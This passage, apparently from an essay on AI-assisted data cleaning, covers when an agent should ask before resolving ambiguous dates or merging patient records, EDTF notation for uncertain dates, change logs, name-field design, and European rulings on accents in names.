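A person who inherits a merged list may not know which convention a record follows, but the agent still has to put something in the table. The agent can ask somebody else, store more than one reading, or keep the original value beside its best guess. Better forms would also prevent some of these doubts.

### When to ask

Fellegi and Sunter used tolerable error rates to decide which record pairs are "possible links" for a person to resolve. An agent can also decide when to ask by weighing the harm of a wrong change against the burden of asking, and this method works for dates and spellings too.

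Let p be the probability that a change is right. If the agent makes the change without asking, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong change > cost of asking

Suppose that finding and repairing a wrong date takes a person 50 minutes, and answering a question takes 2. If the agent is 90% sure, going ahead without asking will take up an average of 0.1 × 50, or 5, minutes of repair time. That is more than the 2 minutes for a question, so the agent should ask. The two times are equal when the agent is 96% sure (1 − 2/50), and above that level it should make the change without asking.

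Matching can go wrong in two ways, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose asking takes 2 minutes, a false merge wastes 50 minutes, and a missed match wastes 20. The agent should merge two records without asking if the probability of a match is above 0.96, and keep them apart without asking if it is below 0.10. Anything in between is a possible link. As match weights, these thresholds are about 4.6 and −3.2.

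The result depends heavily on whether the office counts harm to the person in the record. An office that counts only its own time will ask too rarely, because a wrong merge may deprive that person of a payment or a vote. If that harm is counted as equal to 5,000 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.96% sure.

### One question for each convention

Asking about every doubtful cell soon becomes impractical. Suppose 300 voters spell their surname Xalxo on their forms, but the old roll has Khalkho. At 2 minutes per question, asking about each voter separately would take 10 hours, while asking once whether Xalxo and Khalkho are two spellings of one surname would take 2 minutes.

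The single question is also more valuable than any of the 300, because all the records depend on the same assumption. If n values depend on it, the agent should ask when (1 − p) × n × the cost of one wrong change exceeds the cost of asking. With p at 0.9, the expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × 300 × 50, or 1,500 minutes. The agent would have to be about 99.99% sure before guessing made sense. (This overstates the cost if somebody who discovers the mistake can repair all 300 records together, but by then other people may have acted on them.)

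A yes to this question means only that the difference in spelling shouldn't count against the match. It doesn't prove that any particular voter is the person in the old roll. For Vipin and Bipin, the right answer might be "sometimes", in which case the difference should lower the match score a little.

*Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs* (van Renen, Rengert and colleagues, 2026) describes Dataloom, a tool that has users review cleaning rules instead of individual cells. An agent proposes a rule for one column at a time. The user sees the rule's SQL code, an explanation, and samples of the data before and after the change. Where possible, the samples include values that the rule doesn't change. The user then approves or rejects the rule.

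Van Renen and colleagues argue that a person should stay involved even if agents worked perfectly, because many cleaning decisions have no clear answer and depend on the field. But they didn't test whether users notice a wrong rule. A sample in which 25/04/2024 becomes 2024-04-25 would reassure a user without revealing how the rule treats 03/04/2024. It would be better to include ambiguous dates deliberately and show the result under both orders. One rule per column is also too coarse when the column combines records from two clinics, which may use different date orders.

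They also used a coding agent to write date-reading rules for 50 formats. With these rules, Dataloom read all 50, compared with 8 for pandas and 26 for the database Postgres. The comparison is biased towards Dataloom because the agent had seen the formats. Wider coverage also has a drawback for doubtful dates. A parser that accepts every format can confuse the day and month without the warning users would get if it stopped at an unfamiliar format.

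### Overconfident models and tired reviewers

The cost rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the changes a model rates as 90% certain are right. Language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Suppose a model assigns 98% confidence to a kind of change that is right only 90% of the time. It will calculate an expected loss of 1 minute and make the change, when the real expected loss is 5 minutes. An overconfident model therefore makes changes it should ask about first. The calibration error can also vary between groups, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B when names changed from Latin letters to Devanagari.

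Estimating p from results is safer. If somebody checks 100 past changes of one kind and finds 90 right, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. That whole range is below 0.96, so the agent should ask about such changes, whatever confidence it reports. Each script or source has to be checked separately.

TabClean, by Wang and colleagues, doesn't use stated confidence. Its agents go by the kind of evidence available and are especially cautious about columns with few labelled errors. When a random 1% of each table replaced the chosen sample of labelled rows, average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.77. Precision stayed high, so the loss came mainly from missed repairs. Wrong examples are more dangerous than missing ones, and TabClean reproduced the incorrect dates in Rayyan's reference data.

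Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they have as many cases as the election officers in West Bengal. If a reviewer is right with probability r, asking takes 2 + (1 − r) × 50 minutes on average, including the time lost to the reviewer's mistakes. When the agent is right 90% of the time, asking is worthwhile only if r is above 0.94. A tired reviewer who approves every suggestion is right only as often as the agent, so asking wastes 2 minutes and makes the change look verified.

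An office can measure r by mixing a few cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer's accuracy falls during the day, the office should shorten the queue before it trusts the approvals. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems show people only representative or highly uncertain cases, which would help shorten the queue.

### Writing down both dates

When nobody can say whether 03/04/2024 is 4 March or 3 April, the table can contain both. ISO 8601, the international standard behind dates such as 2024-04-03, has a second part with notation for uncertain dates. Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) sets out this notation in three levels. These are five ways to store the date:

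| Stored value | Meaning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-04-03 | 3 April 2024 | 0 |
| 2024-04-03? | possibly 3 April 2024, but not definitely | 1 |
| 2024-XX-XX | an unspecified day in 2024 | 1 |
| [2024-03-04,2024-04-03] | one of these two dates | 2 |
| {2024-03-04,2024-04-03} | both of these dates | 2 |

Only the square brackets express the actual doubt. The question mark drops the other candidate, and the X's allow any day of the year. Curly brackets would record two visits instead of one. The notation doesn't allow spaces, so an agent that adds one after the comma produces an invalid value.

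Software can comply with the specification by supporting only Level 0. The Library of Congress's *Implementations* lists programs that can handle more, including libraries for .NET and PHP. In other programs, a bracketed date may cause an error or become ordinary text that the program can't sort. Few people seem to use the brackets even where they can. In an undated count by the University of North Texas Libraries, brackets appeared in only 4 of more than 370,000 valid dates. Cataloguers with the item in front of them may rarely need brackets, so the count is weak evidence about demand for them in merged tables.

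A later cleaner may also mistake the notation for an error. Van Renen and colleagues give an example from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which some numbers have letters after them, as in "1.34531 b" and "1.25080 ep". Eurostat uses "b" to mark a break in a series and "ep" to mark an estimated, provisional figure. The paper lists these suffixes among the problems to resolve, and a program does need plain numbers to calculate with. But an agent that deletes the letters without recording them makes a provisional figure look final. Moving them into a separate column leaves plain numbers and keeps the warning.

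### Databases that keep several possible repairs

Brackets mark each cell as separately doubtful, although all the dates from one source usually follow the same order. Suppose a clinic's file contains three visits, dated 03/04/2024, 04/04/2024 and 05/04/2024, and the day comes first with probability 0.9. If the dates share one order, all three visits were in April with probability 0.9, and only one was with probability 0.1. Treating the cells as independent would give a probability of 0.18 that exactly two visits were in April, which is impossible if the dates share an order.

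| Visits in April | If each date is a separate doubt | If all three follow one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 81% | 90% |

The average is 2.8 in both columns, but a count of two is impossible if the clinic used one order throughout. Treating the doubts as separate also makes the chance that only one visit was in April appear to be a tenth of its real size, so a user planning for the worst case would get the wrong answer.

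A probabilistic database can store alternative values for a cell, record which alternatives belong together, and calculate how likely each answer to a query is. Trio, a Stanford University research system from the 2000s, stored alternatives with their confidence and a record of where they came from. A probabilistic database can also handle uncertain matches by keeping one version in which two records describe the same person and another in which they describe different people, then using both to answer queries.

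These systems never became common, partly because computing exact probabilities can take a very long time for some queries. An ordinary database is enough for a few doubtful conventions. For example, the agent can run the query twice, once reading dates as day-first and once as month-first, and report both results. Two independent doubts require four runs and ten require 1,024, so this works only if the agent groups its doubts by convention.

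Running both versions also shows which questions the agent can skip. All three visits were in 2024 under either reading, so a user who wants the yearly total doesn't need to settle the order. The agent can wait until somebody asks for a monthly figure, but by then the person who knew the answer may have left.

### Keeping the original value and a way back

A table with one tidy value per cell can still preserve doubt if the original value remains beside it. For each change, the agent should record the old value, the new value, the rule it applied, its evidence, and the name of anyone who approved it. Unlike bracketed dates, this doesn't require special software.

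TabClean supplies part of such a record. Each repair in its plan specifies a column, a guard, a transformation and the supporting evidence. The program gives the same result each time it runs, so a reviewer can reproduce every change. In the tax table, one program made 118,150 correct repairs. A log of that size is manageable because each entry can cite a rule by number instead of repeating the explanation.

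But a repeatable program isn't necessarily reversible. One of the tax rules turns rates such as 7.0 into 7, and nobody can tell from the cleaned table which sevens the program changed. That hardly matters here, but dates have the same problem. After an agent converts a mixed column, 2024-04-03 may come from 03/04/2024 in a London file or from 04/03/2024 in a Boston file. If the rule for London files turns out to be wrong, the cleaned column alone doesn't show which dates to change back.

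Wang and colleagues require TabClean's output to have exactly the same columns as its input, so it has no extra column for the old values. The owner has to keep the original table separately, with an identifier for each row. In Dataloom, a rule calculates a new column from an existing one, so keeping both would be easy, but in van Renen and colleagues' example, the code splits one column into four and leaves the original out of the result.

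Rerunning a corrected program on the original table will overwrite any values a clerk has since repaired by hand, unless the log contains those repairs too. A later merge may also have relied on the wrong dates, in which case the agent has to reconsider the merge as well as the dates.

Saved programs can go out of date. Wang and colleagues note that formatting conventions may change between batches, and they want stronger checks before a program runs on new data. For example, if a London clinic that has always put the day first sends 04/25/2024, the program should stop so that someone can check the format.

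### Names in fields that fit

A form can prevent some doubts by asking people how they write their own names. Hennepin County, Minnesota's guidance for web designers, *Names and addresses*, recommends a single field for the full name where possible. The field should accept accents and one-letter names, and it shouldn't have a spellchecker. The form should also make clear when a name must match an official document.

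A full name doesn't show how to address someone. W3C's *Personal names around the world* gives the example of Björk Guðmundsdóttir, whose second name means "Guðmundur's daughter" and isn't a family name in the Western sense. Icelanders expect to be called by their given name or full name, so a letter to "Ms. Guðmundsdóttir" would address her incorrectly. A second field for what the person wants to be called solves the problem without any rule about surnames.

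The wording of the fields matters. CogDogBlog's *Forming names* (2025) describes a nomination form with one field for the full name and another for a "greeting name". A number of people typed the same thing in both, and the blogger wondered whether the second prompt needed rewording. Some may have misunderstood it, but a person with only one name would be right to enter it twice. W3C's internationalization group has advised other groups to write "given name" instead of "first name", as Dürst (2018) recalled on its mailing list. In many countries the first word of a name is the family name.

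The W3C article also has a sample form that asks for a name in the person's own alphabet and again in Latin letters. Ishida, the article's author, changed the second field's label to "Latin transcription (if different)" so that people who already use Latin letters don't have to type their names twice. An Indian bank could use such a field to collect the spelling on a customer's passport, so software wouldn't have to generate a spelling such as "gamdhi" for Gandhi. This helps only with new records, because nobody can go back and ask the people on a 2002 roll how they spell their names.

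Some systems need a name split into parts. The Unicode Consortium's rules for formatting personal names have fields for a first and a second surname, as in María José Carreño Quiñones, and allow names with no surname, such as Suparman. A record can also specify the order of the parts. But the rules only format names whose parts somebody has already identified, so they can't be used to decide where to divide an unfamiliar name.

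Other companies still require a simpler structure. Socure, an identity verification company, recommends separate fields for first and last names in its guide *Create Effective Name Collection Form*. A business that collects full names and uses such a service has to split them at some point. It can ask customers how to split their names and send the result to the service without changing the stored name.

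### A customer's accent in Brussels

European courts and regulators have disagreed about whether people can insist on the correct spelling of their name. In February 2018, a customer complained to a Belgian bank that its documents printed his name in capitals without the accent on the é. The bank said its customer database dated from 1995 and used a character code from the 1960s that had no accented letters. Accented letters had since been added to the code, but the bank hadn't updated its database. Computable, a Belgian trade publication, identifies the bank as ING.

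The customer relied on Article 16 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The Belgian data protection authority ordered the bank to comply, and the bank appealed. In Hof van beroep Brussel's *2019/AR/1006* (2019), the city's court of appeal dismissed the bank's case:

- It agreed with the authority that the correct spelling of a name is the one in the official population register. Spelling rules for ordinary words were irrelevant.
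- The customer didn't have to show that the missing accent had harmed him. It also didn't matter that he left the accent out of his own email address.
- The age of the software, the months of work and the cost were no excuse.

The ruling would make it hard to defend an agent that strips accents to make names uniform. Its standard is clear for a man whose identity card has the right accent, but less helpful to someone whose official record contains the mistake, such as Faridul Islam, whom the West Bengal voter list recorded as "Fa. Ridul".

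The authority then examined the bank's systems as a whole. Its *Décision quant au fond 141/2021 du 16 décembre 2021* (Autorité de protection des données, 2021) found that about 150 applications and databases were involved. The authority held that the bank had broken the law by not supporting accents and shouldn't have waited for customers to complain. But it imposed no penalty for this, partly because the bank had by then made the changes. The bank's further appeal to Belgium's highest court was still pending.

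Even the repaired system omits accents in some places. Bank cards leave them out under a worldwide industry standard, and Belgian banks have agreed not to use them in electronic payments in euros. The Autorité de protection des données took note of these exceptions. This is a good model for any system that accepts only one simple value. The database keeps the person's spelling, and software derives a plainer version for each card or payment. The plainer version should never overwrite the original.

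Ireland's regulator reached the opposite result in a similar case. A patient asked a hospital group to record the síneadh fada, the accent that marks a long vowel in Irish. The Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Accuracy* explains that the right to correction isn't absolute and that the hospitals identified patients by number. The Commission also accepted that accents could cause errors when records passed between systems, which might put the patient at risk. But it asked the group to add a note to his file giving the correct form of his name. A note is an easy way to keep the right spelling when the main field can't hold it, though staff may never open it.

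The Irish position may change. Decisis' *de Spainn v An Coimisiun um Chosaint Sonrai*, a summary of a later case, reports that the High Court set aside the Commission's rejection of a complaint against an airline and a bank. The Commission had agreed that its decision was flawed, and must now consider expert evidence on whether the companies' computers could process the fada. The Journal's *Irish speakers have long pushed for the use of the fada* reported in April 2026 that other complaints were pending. A bill before parliament would count a missing fada as an inaccuracy unless the person had asked to leave it out.

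In the Netherlands, *Uitspraak 2023-0777* (2023), a decision by the financial services complaints body Kifid, rejected a customer's claim about an incomplete name in a banking app, where only the customer and the bank could see it. The decisions differ partly because the names were used differently, so a company can't assume that the Brussels ruling settles every case.

### The privacy cost of old spellings

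Keeping every version of a name can also harm people, because an old spelling may reveal a former marriage, a change of religion or a gender transition. The GDPR requires organizations to hold no more personal data than they need. A change log should therefore have fewer readers than the table, and the organization should delete old values once nobody needs them to check or undo a change. If a person has asked for a new name, an agent that reverses a batch of edits must not bring back the old one.

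The Belgian case touched on this problem. The bank had used the complaining customer's surname as a label for its accent project in internal notes, emails and tests. Inspectors objected that the bank could have used any accented word. The Autorité de protection des données rejected the objection because only a seven-member committee and the few employees who needed the emails had seen the name. The decision concerned a project label, so it doesn't settle how long a company may keep an old spelling, but it suggests that restricting access counts in the company's favour.

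### Five visits, from the raw list to the final table

Suppose a user merges the visitor lists of two clinics and asks an agent to standardize the dates and combine duplicate patients:

| Row | Clinic | Name | Date of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | María José Carreño Quiñones | 25/04/2024 |
| 2 | London | Md Rahim Uddin | 03/04/2024 |
| 3 | London | Suparman | 07/05/2024 |
| 4 | Boston | Mohammed Rahim Uddin | 03/04/2024 |
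| 5 | Boston | Björk Guðmundsdóttir | 05/06/2024 |

The agent saves an untouched copy and then looks for evidence of the date order. The date in row 1 is only valid with the day first, and no other London date contradicts that order, so the agent applies it to rows 2 and 3. It records this as an inference from one date. The Boston dates could be in either order.

The agent is 90% sure that Boston put the month first, because most Americans do. Two dates depend on the assumption, so at 50 minutes for each wrong date, the expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × 2 × 50, or 10 minutes. A question costs 2, so the agent asks which order Boston used. The user doesn't know but promises to find out. Until then, the table contains both readings:

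| Row | Original date | Stored date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25/04/2024 | 2024-04-25 | there is no month 25 |
| 2 | 03/04/2024 | 2024-04-03 | London order, inferred from row 1 |
| 3 | 07/05/2024 | 2024-05-07 | London order, inferred from row 1 |
| 4 | 03/04/2024 | [2024-03-04,2024-04-03] | Boston order unknown |
| 5 | 05/06/2024 | [2024-05-06,2024-06-05] | Boston order unknown, same question as row 4 |

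The user can already work with this table. All five visits were in the first half of 2024, whichever date order Boston used. If the user wants the number of visits in April, the agent answers "two or three" and explains that the count depends on the date in row 4.

The names need fewer changes. The agent leaves Suparman's family name blank and notes that the blank is intentional. It keeps both of María José's family names and all of Björk's accented letters. If the billing system accepts only plain letters, the agent sends it "Gudmundsdottir" and does not change the patient list.

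Rows 2 and 4 may belong to the same man, because "Md" is a common short form of Mohammed. But many men share the name, and the list has no birth dates. The agent puts the probability of a match at 0.6, between the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.96, so it marks the pair as a possible link and asks the clinics for the birth dates.

The Boston clinic replies that it puts the month first. The agent changes rows 4 and 5 to 2024-03-04 and 2024-05-06, adds the clinic's answer to the log, and corrects the April count to two. The birth dates agree, which raises the probability of a match above 0.96. The agent combines the two records under one patient number but keeps both spellings and both row numbers. If the clinics later discover that they have two patients with the same name and birth date, they can separate the records.
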